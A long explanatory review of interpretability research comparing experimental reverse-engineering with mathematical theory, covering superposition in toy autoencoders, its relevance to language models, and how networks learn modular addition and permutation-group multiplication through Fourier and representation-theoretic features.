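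In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activation for a weekday at constant speed around the circle in an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The later layers and the output changed little near each of the seven days and quickly between them. If the points between days stood for times of day, "late on Monday" should lie well on the way to Tuesday. But adding a clock time to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and adding "very rainy" moved it by a similar amount. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

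The symmetry theorem is compatible with this, because it predicts positions only for words that exist. When Karkada and colleagues treated each of the 365 dates, such as "January 1", as a separate word, the embeddings filled in the whole loop. There are only seven weekdays, so the curve researchers draw through them is an interpolation.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how the same Llama model works out which month is six months after August. They found the circle of months at the word "August", as expected. But the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and only then converts 14 into February. When they copied the relevant part of the activations from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction made it answer 14. A group of 28 neurons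 in one layer does the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The answers are arranged in a circle only several layers later.

The co-occurrence statistics of months can explain the circle at "August", but they would not have led a theorist to expect the model to calculate through ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues had to intervene on the trained model to learn that the calculation does not use the circle.

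## Can theory predict when a network stores more features than it has dimensions?

Word2vec fits 10,000 words into 200 dimensions, so the vectors of different words have to overlap. Many interpretability researchers think that language models also store more features than they have dimensions, which they call superposition. Sparse autoencoders depend on this idea, because they are built to extract far more features than the activations have dimensions. When one feature is present, every feature whose direction overlaps with it also appears slightly present. If the features are independent, a linear autoencoder doesn't lower its loss by storing more of them than it has dimensions. To find out when a nonlinear network does, researchers need a network whose true features they know.

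### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, made up the features themselves. Each input is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is usually zero and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m hidden units, with m smaller than n, and rebuilds it with a ReLU:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column i of W gives the direction that represents feature i. The column's length is about 1 if the network stores the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The vector b holds one adjustable constant, called a bias, for each output. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by its importance.

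Elhage and colleagues first trained networks with 20 features and five hidden units. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, as a linear autoencoder would. As they made the features active less often, the network stored additional ones in pairs of opposite directions, beginning with the less important features. When the features were very rarely active, they all overlapped.

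They then gave 400 equally important features to a network with 30 hidden units and measured what share of a dimension each feature received. The shares clustered at particular fractions. Each feature gets 1/2 in an opposite pair, 2/3 in a triangle of three, 3/4 in a tetrahedron of four and 2/5 in a pentagon of five. The researchers thought there was a good chance that this neat geometry is partly specific to the toy model.

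A calculation explains why such shapes appear. If features are rare, most of the loss comes from inputs with a single active feature. Suppose feature i has the value 1 and the others are zero. The output for another feature j should be zero, but it is ReLU(w_j·w_i + b_j), where w_i and w_j are the features' directions. With no bias, this is zero whenever the directions are at least 90 degrees apart, so negative overlaps add nothing to the loss. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps. Arranging the directions to reduce the remaining loss resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how electric charges that repel each other arrange themselves on a sphere. Several of the shapes found in training are among its solutions. The argument explains the kind of shape that appears, but it does not determine which one a network of this size will form at a given sparsity.

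### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, in which two equally important features share one hidden unit, can be worked out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other, and an active feature is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1. A feature's mean is then p/2 and its variance is p/3 − p²/4.

One option is to store the first feature and drop the second. The network rebuilds the first perfectly, and its best constant guess for the second is the mean. The cost is the variance of the second feature:

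p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1) and no bias. The outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. If the features have the values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller value averages 1/6, so the two errors together cost 1/3. Both features are active with probability p², which makes the cost

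p²/3.

Storing both features gives a lower loss than storing one when p is below 4/7. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 with one feature stored and 0.003 with both. Without the ReLU there would be no threshold, because the loss would be p/3 − p²/4 whichever direction the network stored.

The calculation compares two candidates and doesn't prove that either is the global minimum. At p = 0.1, adding a bias of about 0.002 to both outputs of the second candidate lowers its loss by about 0.2 percent, because the bias slightly corrects the outputs that are too small when both features are active.

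*Toy Models of Superposition* makes the same kind of comparison for features of unequal importance and adds a third candidate, storing only the second feature. Both the formulas and the trained networks showed an abrupt switch between dropping the extra feature and storing it. Such comparisons can be misleading because a half-trained network can look superposed. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a network with 20 features and 20 hidden units, enough for every feature to have its own dimension. At the highest sparsity, about 82 percent of the features still counted as superposed after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the network learns them slowly.

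### The Persian Rug

Comparing candidates one by one becomes hopeless with thousands of features. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, found that the problem becomes easier again if the network is very large and no feature is special, meaning that all have the same importance and the same p. They also let the encoding and decoding weights differ. Multiplying the two sets of weights gives an n-by-n matrix M, and output i is

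ReLU(M_ii x_i + Σ M_ij x_j + b_i),

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference.

Cowsik and colleagues found that the features in trained networks became statistically interchangeable as the networks grew. The diagonal entries of M approached a common value a, and the biases approached a common value b. The interference behaved more and more like Gaussian noise, equally strong for every feature. If this symmetry holds, each output is ReLU(a(x + ν) + b), where ν is noise with standard deviation σ, and the loss depends only on a, b and σ.

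Training can choose a and b freely, but σ has a lower limit. Rescale M so that its diagonal entries are 1. They then add up to n, and so do the eigenvalues, of which at most m are nonzero because everything passes through m hidden units. The squares of all the entries add up to at least the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest, at n²/m, when the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the n diagonal ones and dividing by n rows leaves at least n/m − 1 per row for the interference. Each interfering feature contributes its own variance, so, averaged over the features,

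σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1).

With ten features per hidden unit and p = 0.1, the noise is at least 0.53, slightly more than the average active value of 0.5. With p = 0.01 it can be as low as 0.17.

Cowsik and colleagues then built weights by hand that reach this limit. They started from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are at right angles to each other, and combined m randomly chosen rows into an M with equal nonzero eigenvalues. The result looks like a patterned carpet, which gave the paper its name. After they tuned a and b numerically, the hand-built network's loss was practically the same as that of trained networks over the range of widths they plotted. The off-diagonal weights of the trained networks look like random noise. The individual weights therefore apparently don't matter as long as σ is as small as possible, and someone who tried to reverse-engineer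 the network weight by weight would be trying to interpret accidents of training.

The formula also gives a scaling law for rare features. When the number of hidden units per feature, r = m/n, is much smaller than p, the loss per feature is about p/3, as if the network stored nothing. When r is much larger than p, the loss is proportional to p²/r, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving p then cuts the loss to roughly a quarter, whereas the loss of a linear autoencoder only halves. The lower bound behind this law holds for any function that acts on each output separately, so replacing the ReLU with another such function can improve the scaling by at most a logarithmic factor.

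The limit on σ is proven, as is the fact that the hand-built weights reach it. The scaling law can be calculated from the assumptions of symmetry and Gaussian noise. But the evidence for the symmetry comes from measurements of trained networks with up to 8,192 features, and the claim that these networks found the best symmetric solution rests on the match between the two loss curves. The argument doesn't rule out a better solution that lacks the symmetry. The theorists also looked inside trained networks before they knew which assumption to make, so their approach was not purely analytical.

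### When the symmetry breaks

A solution can represent identical features differently. In the two-feature example, when p is above 4/7, the candidate with the lower loss drops one of two interchangeable features. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, found the same behaviour in large networks. They trained the toy model on 10,000 identical features, of which 50 were active on average. Wide networks stored all the features about equally strongly. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, one with ordinary lengths and one with lengths close to zero.

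Their explanation compares the costs of storing and dropping a feature. Dropping one costs about the same at any width. Storing it exposes it to interference, which shrinks as the network gets wider. If E is the average number of active features, the two costs become comparable at a critical width that grows like

E log(n/E).

For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265, times a constant of order one that depends on how much the active features vary. Even below the critical width, the networks stored more features than they had dimensions.

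Cowsik and colleagues had also seen uneven features in some of their smaller networks, but they suspected the small size was responsible. Their scaling law still holds, since Guo and colleagues found the predicted loss on both sides of the transition. Below the critical width, however, the symmetric account predicts the wrong representation even though it correctly predicts how the loss scales. A matching loss is therefore weaker evidence for a derived representation than it appears.

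The newer theory wrongly predicts that the loss of very large networks depends only on how often features occur on average. The trained networks had a lower loss when some features were more frequent than others. They gave the frequent features more room, which the theory's approximation does not allow. A correction by Guo and colleagues explains the direction of the effect, but it is accurate only for small differences in frequency.

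Two other groups obtained full proofs by changing the problem. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) replaces the ReLU with an odd power, such as the cube, and uses inputs that are symmetric around zero. It bounds how far any choice of weights can reduce the loss. With d hidden units, the reduction is of order pd if features don't overlap. A cubic network with overlapping features can achieve a reduction of order pd³, provided that p is below about 1/d³ and there are more than d³ features. For ten hidden units, that is a hundred times the reduction without overlap, up to unknown constants. Unlike the other calculations, this result applies to the true global minimum, but networks with a ReLU may behave differently.

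In *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) keep the ReLU but change the measure of success. They call the analysis in *The Persian Rug* heuristic. Every feature is either 0 or 1, and the output only has to be positive for exactly the active features. They prove that, for suitably spread directions, a layer with d units does this with high probability when the average number of active features is up to order d/log n. If the network has to succeed on every combination of active features, they guarantee this only for up to about √d of them. The first result implies nearly the same relation between width and sparsity as the critical width of Guo and colleagues, despite the different criterion. It shows that good weights exist, but not that training finds them.

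### Changing the loss

All the trained networks so far used squared error. In a 2026 LessWrong post, Linda and Phil warned that squared error is a bad choice for a toy model meant to show superposition. Their networks have a linear readout with no ReLU at the output. They computed the loss for several arrangements of features when exactly one feature is active, and found the same value whether or not the features overlapped. They suspected that this holds for every arrangement that uses all the hidden units, but had not proved it.

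Suppose T features pass through D hidden units, and exactly one feature is active at a time, each with equal probability. For any encoder that uses all D dimensions, the best linear decoder makes the whole network a projection onto a D-dimensional subspace. The average squared error is (T − D)/T for every such subspace. With three features and two units, for example, the loss is 1/3 both for a network that arranges the features in a symmetric triangle and for one that drops the third feature.

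This is consistent with the earlier results. In Elhage and colleagues' model, the ReLU comes after the readout and can remove interference, so squared error does favour superposition, as the two-feature calculation shows. The warning is correct for linear readouts but doesn't apply to all toy models.

With a linear readout, the choice of loss determines whether the network stores more features than it has dimensions. An error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives the same total squared error as an error of about 0.71 on each. If the loss is the fourth power of the error, spreading the error evenly halves the loss. In Linda's experiments with two hidden units, squared error produced a different arrangement on almost every run, while cross-entropy consistently produced well-separated directions.

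Linda also points to a related experiment on networks that compute with their features instead of only storing them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced a network with 50 ReLU units that has to compute the ReLU of 100 sparse inputs. It seemed to do more computations than it had units, until Bhagat and colleagues traced its advantage to a connection that let the inputs bypass the units. Without this connection, a network trained with squared error computed half the outputs well and ignored the rest. When experimenters trained it with the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well, as it did with every other exponent above 2 that they tried.

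Weight decay can affect superposition as much as the exponent does. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) trained the toy model with different amounts of weight decay. With strong decay, the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions. When they instead pushed the length of every feature's direction towards 1, it stored nearly all the features. A theorist who leaves weight decay out of the loss could therefore predict superposition where training produces hardly any.

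### Correlated features

The theories above also assume that features occur independently, but words do not. Suppose the two features in the small example always occur together and with the same value x. Opposite directions would then be the worst choice, because the two contributions cancel and the network outputs zero. If both features instead point the same way with weight 0.71, the hidden activation is 1.41x and the network rebuilds both perfectly, because the overlap that caused errors before now contributes to the correct output.

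In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out common function words, and recorded which appeared in each chunk of text. They then trained the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues to compress and rebuild these lists. As in the toy model, the features are known, but their correlations come from language.

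The network used related words to reconstruct each other. It reconstructed "Beatles" poorly when the word appeared alone, but much better when the surrounding words were also present. In 81 percent of the test samples containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction. The ReLU and a negative bias stopped the network from adding "Beatles" to most similar texts that didn't contain it. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the months formed a circle, as they do in word embeddings. Training would not favor either pattern if the features were independent.

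Prieto and colleagues offer a partial theory of when this happens. To filter out interference with the ReLU, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to the number of features. If it projects the data onto m principal components instead, the squared weights add up to only m. For 10,000 words and 200 hidden units, the totals are 10,000 and 200, so weight decay favours the projection whenever the correlations are strong enough for it to work. In line with this, the word clusters were clear with 200 hidden units, weaker with 800, and clear again when the researchers added weight decay to the larger network.

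In a smaller experiment with twelve features correlated in a cycle, networks with fewer than six hidden units arranged the features in a circle, while those with six to ten units used opposite pairs. A network with twelve units had room to store every feature separately, and the circle disappeared. The representation therefore depends on the network's width as well as the correlations, and Prieto and colleagues say that they cannot yet calculate in general which mechanism will dominate. Both mechanisms can also occur in the same network. In one with 800 hidden units, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others required a nonlinear decoder.

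### From toy models to language models

Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and much of that uncertainty remains. The toy model is trained to reconstruct its input, whereas a language model is trained to predict the next token and can discard information that doesn't help. More importantly, the calculations start from a list of features and their frequencies, which nobody has for a language model.

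Liu and colleagues got around this by treating each token as a feature. In four families of open models with about 100 million to 70 billion weights, they measured the overlap between the output vectors, one for each token in the vocabulary. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, as the toy model predicts for strong superposition. But this is weak evidence, because random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/m.

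The test of the loss is more informative. If overlap is the main source of error, the part of the loss that depends on model size should also fall as 1/m. Liu and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. However, wider models usually also have more layers, and they acknowledge that the layers' processing may add an error of similar size. They also mention that another theory, in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent noise, predicts the same exponent. They describe their analysis as shallow and say they have not rigorously solved the toy model.

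The predicted critical width, below which a model starts to drop features, would be a sharper test. Guo and colleagues cite work by Sarkar and Deka, who trained small models to imitate a larger language model and found that the loss stopped improving below a width that scales as the formula predicts. Applying the formula to a given model requires the number of features, n, and the average number active at a time, E. An error in n changes the result little because n enters through a logarithm, but an error in E matters more. With a million features and 100 active at a time, the formula gives about 920 dimensions, leaving out the unknown constant. With 1,000 active, it gives about 6,900. A model with 4,096 dimensions would have room for every feature in the first case and would drop many in the second.

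Researchers cannot simply take the missing number from a sparse autoencoder, because the settings they choose largely determine how many of its features are active. Guo and colleagues suggest that one could eventually reverse the calculation and infer the number of features in natural language from the losses of language models. This would require independent evidence that the theory holds for those models, because the formula gives some number of features for any measured loss, even if the theory is wrong.

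## What happened when both approaches studied the same small network?

Researchers know everything a network has to learn for some small tasks, whereas nobody can list the features of natural language. Modular addition is the most studied of these tasks. It adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number p. A clock does this with p = 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. There are only p² possible input pairs, so an experimenter can check a trained network on all of them, and a theorist can write down the population loss exactly. Both have done so for very similar networks, which makes this task the closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

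In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small transformers on part of the answer table for modular arithmetic and similar tasks. The networks soon answered every training question correctly but failed on unseen ones. Much later in training, accuracy on the unseen questions often rose sharply. This late, sudden generalisation became known as grokking. It suggested that the networks had moved from memorised answers to a general method, but researchers could not tell which method from accuracy alone.

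### A transformer that adds by rotating

Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer to find out how it did addition modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). They had trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible questions, with strong weight decay. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on the rest after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

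The network places each number on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, and the embedding stores the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the remainder takes care of itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The attention and MLP layers combine the stored values using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb), with w = 2πk/p,

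and a matching one for the sine. The output layer gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies.

Take p = 5 and the question 2 + 4, whose answer is 1. Only two different frequencies exist, and they give these scores:

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
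| 0 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores 0.69 higher than the runner-up. With both frequencies, the lead is 2.5, because answers that score close to the right one at one frequency score much lower at the other. For p = 113, a single frequency would give a lead of only about 0.0015. The transformer used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

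Nanda and colleagues noticed periodic patterns in the weights and activations, then tested whether the network depended on them. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95 percent of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores (one for each question and candidate answer). Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss much worse, while keeping only those five reduced it by 70 percent. Of the 512 units in the MLP, 433 closely followed a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency, and replacing these units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3 percent. Erasing the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the MLP to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of random guessing.

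This is much stronger evidence than the Dallas experiment provides about Claude 3.5 Haiku, because it covers every possible input and the formulas replace most of the MLP instead of altering a few features. Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results in transformers with different depths, moduli and amounts of data. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that later researchers obtained qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task by changing the training settings.

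Knowing the final method also let Nanda and colleagues look for it earlier in training. They measured how well the network did on all questions using only the five frequencies, and how well it did on the training questions without them. For the first 1,400 passes the network memorised the training answers, and the five frequencies played no part. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it gradually built the circular method, although its loss on unseen questions hardly moved. That loss fell suddenly only in the next stage, when weight decay removed the memorised answers that interfered with the method. Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the sudden fall would come, and their analysis did not explain why training produced the circular method.

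### Writing the weights down

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, used a simpler network with no attention and a single hidden layer whose units square their input. Squaring is enough to multiply, since (u + v)² contains the product 2uv. Gromov gave an explicit formula for weights that solve the task. A unit with frequency k gives the first number the weight cos(wa + φ₁) and the second cos(wb + φ₂), and it passes its activation to candidate answer c with the weight cos(wc + φ₃). The angles φ are called phases, and they have to satisfy

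φ₁ + φ₂ = φ₃.

Multiplying out the cosines shows that each unit then contributes ½ cos(w(a + b − c)), the same score as in the transformer, along with several unwanted waves that still contain the phases. If the phases vary randomly from unit to unit, the unwanted waves cancel while the wanted ones add up, and the cancellation improves as the network gets wider.

The formula proves that such a solution exists, but not that training finds it. Gromov's evidence for the latter came from trained networks, whose weights were periodic and whose phases nearly satisfied the condition. Training produced phases that cancelled the unwanted waves somewhat more completely than random phases would. *Assign and Add* (2026) later reported a unit that almost perfectly matches Gromov's expression for frequency 11, in a model trained on a more complicated arithmetic task.

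The two studies differ on what causes grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that their transformers did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation. Gromov's networks grokked with squared error, plain gradient descent and no regularisation, although weight decay sped it up. Both observations can be right because the networks and losses differ, but neither can apply to grokking in general.

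### Why the largest margin requires circles

In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why training produces Fourier features, the sines and cosines just described, when other solutions exist. As an example of another solution, they construct a network that answers every question correctly with weights that mix many frequencies.

Their explanation uses the margin, which for one question is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of a wrong one. The margin of the whole network is its smallest margin over all questions, with the total size of the weights held fixed. Wei and colleagues had earlier proved that minimising cross-entropy with a very small penalty on the weights leads to the largest possible margin. They could therefore look for the network with the largest margin instead of analysing the loss directly.

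A minimum over questions is hard to maximise, so Morwani and colleagues replaced it with the average over all questions and all wrong answers. This average margin is the sum of the units' contributions. For each frequency, a unit contributes the product of that frequency's strengths in its two sets of input weights and its output weights, and its total contribution is the sum of these products. The phases also matter, and the best choice again satisfies Gromov's condition. If a unit puts everything into one frequency, it contributes 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 on a suitable scale. If it divides its squared weights equally between two frequencies, each strength is 0.71 and it contributes 2 × 0.71³ = 0.71. The best unit therefore uses a single frequency.

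The last step is to combine such units so that every question has the same margin and all the wrong answers tie. The smallest margin then equals the average margin. Since the smallest can never exceed the average, and the average is already as large as possible, no network can have a larger smallest margin. The wrong answers tie only if every frequency appears. In the table for p = 5, they tie only when both frequencies are present.

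The theorem covers a network with one hidden layer of at least 4(p − 1) squaring units, trained on the complete answer table. It also requires an unusual penalty, the sum of the cubed lengths of the units' weight vectors, whereas weight decay uses the sum of the squared lengths. Networks trained under these conditions had almost perfectly pure frequencies. In a ReLU network with ordinary weight decay, the strongest frequency typically held about 90 percent of a unit's power, so the prediction was still roughly right.

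For p = 113, the theorem requires all 56 frequencies, but the transformer used only five. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that this difference is typical, since networks with one hidden layer find about p/2 frequencies and one-layer transformers find three to eight. The theorem is correct for the kind of network it assumes, but applying it to the transformer would have predicted the right kind of feature and too many frequencies.

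### How the frequencies appear

A margin theorem describes the end of training, while *Alternating Gradient Flows* derives the path training takes, for a network of squaring units trained with squared error from almost zero weights. At first every unit is dormant, with weights too small to affect the output. Each unit slowly turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error. The first units to reach that direction grow quickly, which lowers the loss. The other units then repeat the process with the error that is left, so the loss falls in steps.

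The predicted order of the steps depends on how the numbers are encoded as inputs. The usual choice is a one-hot vector, a list of p entries that are all zero except for a single 1. *Alternating Gradient Flows* also allows any other pattern, shifted by one place for each successive number, and proves that the network learns the pattern's frequencies from strongest to weakest. One experiment used p = 20 and a pattern with three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5. Each frequency contributes its squared strength divided by p to the loss, so the predicted loss starts at 6.56 and falls to 1.56, 0.31 and then zero as the network learns each frequency. The loss during training closely followed these steps. The proof assumes that a whole group of units becomes active at once. The theory's two-step description has been proved to match real gradient descent, as the starting weights shrink, only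 for a simpler kind of network.

A one-hot vector contains every frequency with equal strength, so for the inputs that Nanda and colleagues used, the theory predicts no order at all. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied what decides the matter in that case. They used cross-entropy and one-hot inputs, and sent both numbers through the same weights. Gromov's condition then says that the output phase must be twice the input phase. For one frequency in one unit, let α be its strength in the input weights, β its strength in the output weights and D the error in the phase condition. While all weights are small,

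dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D and dβ/dt = pα² cos D,

and D itself shrinks towards zero. A better-aligned frequency grows faster, and a larger one both grows and aligns faster. Suppose two frequencies in the same unit are already aligned, one starts 10 percent stronger than the other, and α = √2β for both, which makes the equations easy to solve. By the time the stronger one has grown a hundredfold, the weaker has grown only tenfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery, because the random starting weights decide which frequency each unit ends up with.

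They also found that while the weights are small, the cross-entropy loss is approximately a constant minus the average margin, the quantity that Morwani and colleagues maximised in their proof. Early training therefore pushes the weights in the direction the theorem describes, even without the unusual penalty.

The analysis uses units that square their input, while the experiments mostly used ReLU. To justify the difference, He and colleagues trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 23 and then replaced the ReLU with other functions, without retraining. Accuracy remained perfect with the square, the fourth power or the absolute value, but fell to about 4 percent, no better than guessing, with the cube or with no nonlinear function. Because the trained network's phases are symmetric, only the even part of the ReLU matters, and the square is a reasonable substitute for it.

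Their formula for the finished network also shows a flaw in the network that the simple cosine formula leaves out. Because the two inputs share their weights, one kind of unwanted wave does not cancel, and it adds smaller peaks at a + a and b + b. For 2 + 4 modulo 5, the correct answer 1 scores 1.5, the answers 4 and 3 (2 + 2 and 4 + 4) score 0.25, and the remaining two score −1, all multiplied by a factor that grows during training. The network still answers correctly, but the correct answer's lead over the next-highest score is half as large as in the cosine formula.

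### How far the proofs are from the transformer

The derivations differ from the transformer, and from each other, in almost every component of training. The last two rows of the table cover groups in general, including modular addition. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the staircase theory, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the lottery analysis.

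| Work | Network | Loss | Regularisation | Training questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues (dissection) | One-layer ReLU transformer | Cross-entropy | Weight decay | 30% |
| Gromov | One hidden layer, squaring units | Squared error | None needed | About half |
| Morwani and colleagues | One hidden layer, squaring units | Cross-entropy | Vanishing penalty on cubed lengths | All |
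| *Alternating Gradient Flows* | One hidden layer, squaring units | Squared error | None; tiny starting weights | All |
| He and colleagues, addition | One hidden layer, squaring units | Cross-entropy | None; tiny starting weights | All |
| Marchetti and colleagues | One hidden layer, polynomial units | Squared error | None; tiny starting weights | All |
| He and colleagues, groups | One hidden layer, squaring units | Cross-entropy | None; weight directions and sizes trained separately | All |

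None of the proofs includes attention. The last column is equally important, because a network trained on every question has no unseen questions left and so cannot grok. The theorems about training therefore explain where the Fourier features come from, but not the delayed generalisation that made the task famous. He and colleagues describe grokking as memorisation followed by two stages of generalisation, but they base this on measurements of a network trained on 75 percent of the questions with weight decay. Their stages resemble those of Nanda and colleagues, except that the loss on unseen questions starts to fall while the weights are still growing.

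Two later works come closer to the original setting. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) derives an approximate equation for cross-entropy training with weight decay, and reports that the equation's leading terms are enough for a network to generalise to unseen questions. FACT, the formula for a layer's features at the end of training, also captures grokking on modular arithmetic.

### Two readings of networks that multiply permutations

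Experimenters next asked whether the circular method was a special case of something more general. A permutation rearranges objects, and carrying out two in a row gives another permutation. The 120 permutations of five objects therefore form a group, and a network can learn the group's multiplication table just as it learns addition. Unlike in addition, the order usually matters, which makes the task harder.

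Mathematicians study groups by assigning a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. They call this assignment a representation, but it is called a matrix representation here to avoid confusion with a network's activations. A matrix representation is irreducible if it can't be split into smaller ones. For modular addition, the irreducible ones are essentially the rotations at each frequency.

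Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that networks use the matrices directly. In their account, as Morwani and colleagues summarise it, the network turns the inputs a and b into matrices R(a) and R(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer c by

trace( R(a) R(b) R(c⁻¹) ),

where c⁻¹ undoes c and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For five objects there is a matrix representation with 4 × 4 matrices in which the trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one. If c is the right answer, undoing it returns all five objects to their places and the score is 4. The best wrong answers leave two objects swapped and score 2.

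In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2024) examined similar networks and described a different algorithm. They found units that respond to cosets, which are sets such as "all permutations that move object 2 to place 4". A network can work out the combined permutation from such facts. For example, if the first permutation moves object 1 to place 2, and the second moves whatever is in place 2 to place 3, then the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 3.

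Similar weights can support both readings. Suppose a unit's weight for the permutation g is v·R(g)u, where R is the 4 × 4 matrix representation and u and v are fixed vectors. If u is the direction that belongs to object 2 and v the direction that belongs to place 4, the weight is 0.8 for the 24 permutations that move object 2 to place 4, and −0.2 for the other 96. These weights pass both the test of whether they are built from the entries of R and the test of whether they depend only on a coset, with a perfect fit each time. Neither test shows what the network computes with them.

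Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for a stricter test in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*. They proposed an account that combines elements of both readings. Each unit uses one irreducible matrix representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, but its vectors come from a small set that the group only shuffles, which produces the coset patterns. They then turned this account into a computer proof that uses a network's weights to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Running all 14,400 questions also gives such a guarantee, so the test of an explanation is how much it reduces the computation the proof needs.

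For permutations of five objects, a proof based on the new account took about a third as long as checking every question. It guaranteed at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks that Wu and colleagues trained. They could not obtain any useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone. This shows that the earlier accounts left out structure that a proof needs, but not that they were false, since someone else might find a better proof based on them. The new account is also incomplete, because its proof did not reach the 95 percent guarantee for more than half of the networks.

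Theorists have since derived part of this structure. A theorem by He and colleagues shows that, for any finite group, a random start almost surely leads each unit to a single irreducible matrix representation (together with its mirror image, if the matrices have complex entries), with weights of the form v·R(g)u, as in the calculation above. But the theorem does not specify u and v. With most choices, the weights take many different values and show no coset pattern, so the theorem does not explain the cosets that Stander and colleagues observed in ReLU networks. Morwani and colleagues had earlier proved a margin theorem for groups that also gives each unit a single matrix representation. Its strongest version depends on a technical condition that permutations satisfy only up to five objects.

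### Who found what first

The experimenters found the Fourier features first. In the work that led to the 2023 paper by Nanda and colleagues, Tom Lieberum noticed periodic patterns inside a trained transformer, and Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. Gromov's paper cites an earlier blog post on reverse-engineering such a transformer. Morwani and colleagues started from the published findings on addition and permutations and asked why they should hold. In the paper by He and colleagues, measurements of trained networks likewise guided the choice of which patterns to prove and which activation function to assume. None of these derivations came before the reverse-engineering, although the symmetry of the task might have suggested Fourier analysis to a theorist in advance.

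The theorists did make predictions that the experimenters had been unable to confirm. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that networks learn smaller matrix representations before larger ones, but the evidence was unclear. Marchetti and colleagues derived the order for networks that combine a sequence of k group elements. With one-hot inputs and real matrices of size n × n, the priority of a matrix representation is proportional to

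1/n^((k−1)/2).

For two elements, a 1 × 1 representation has only twice the priority of a 4 × 4 one, an advantage that is easy to miss among random starting weights. For five elements, it has 16 times the priority. Marchetti and colleagues then trained networks on longer sequences and found that the order became pronounced. Earlier experiments had all used pairs, and repeating them many times might not have explained why the result was so faint.

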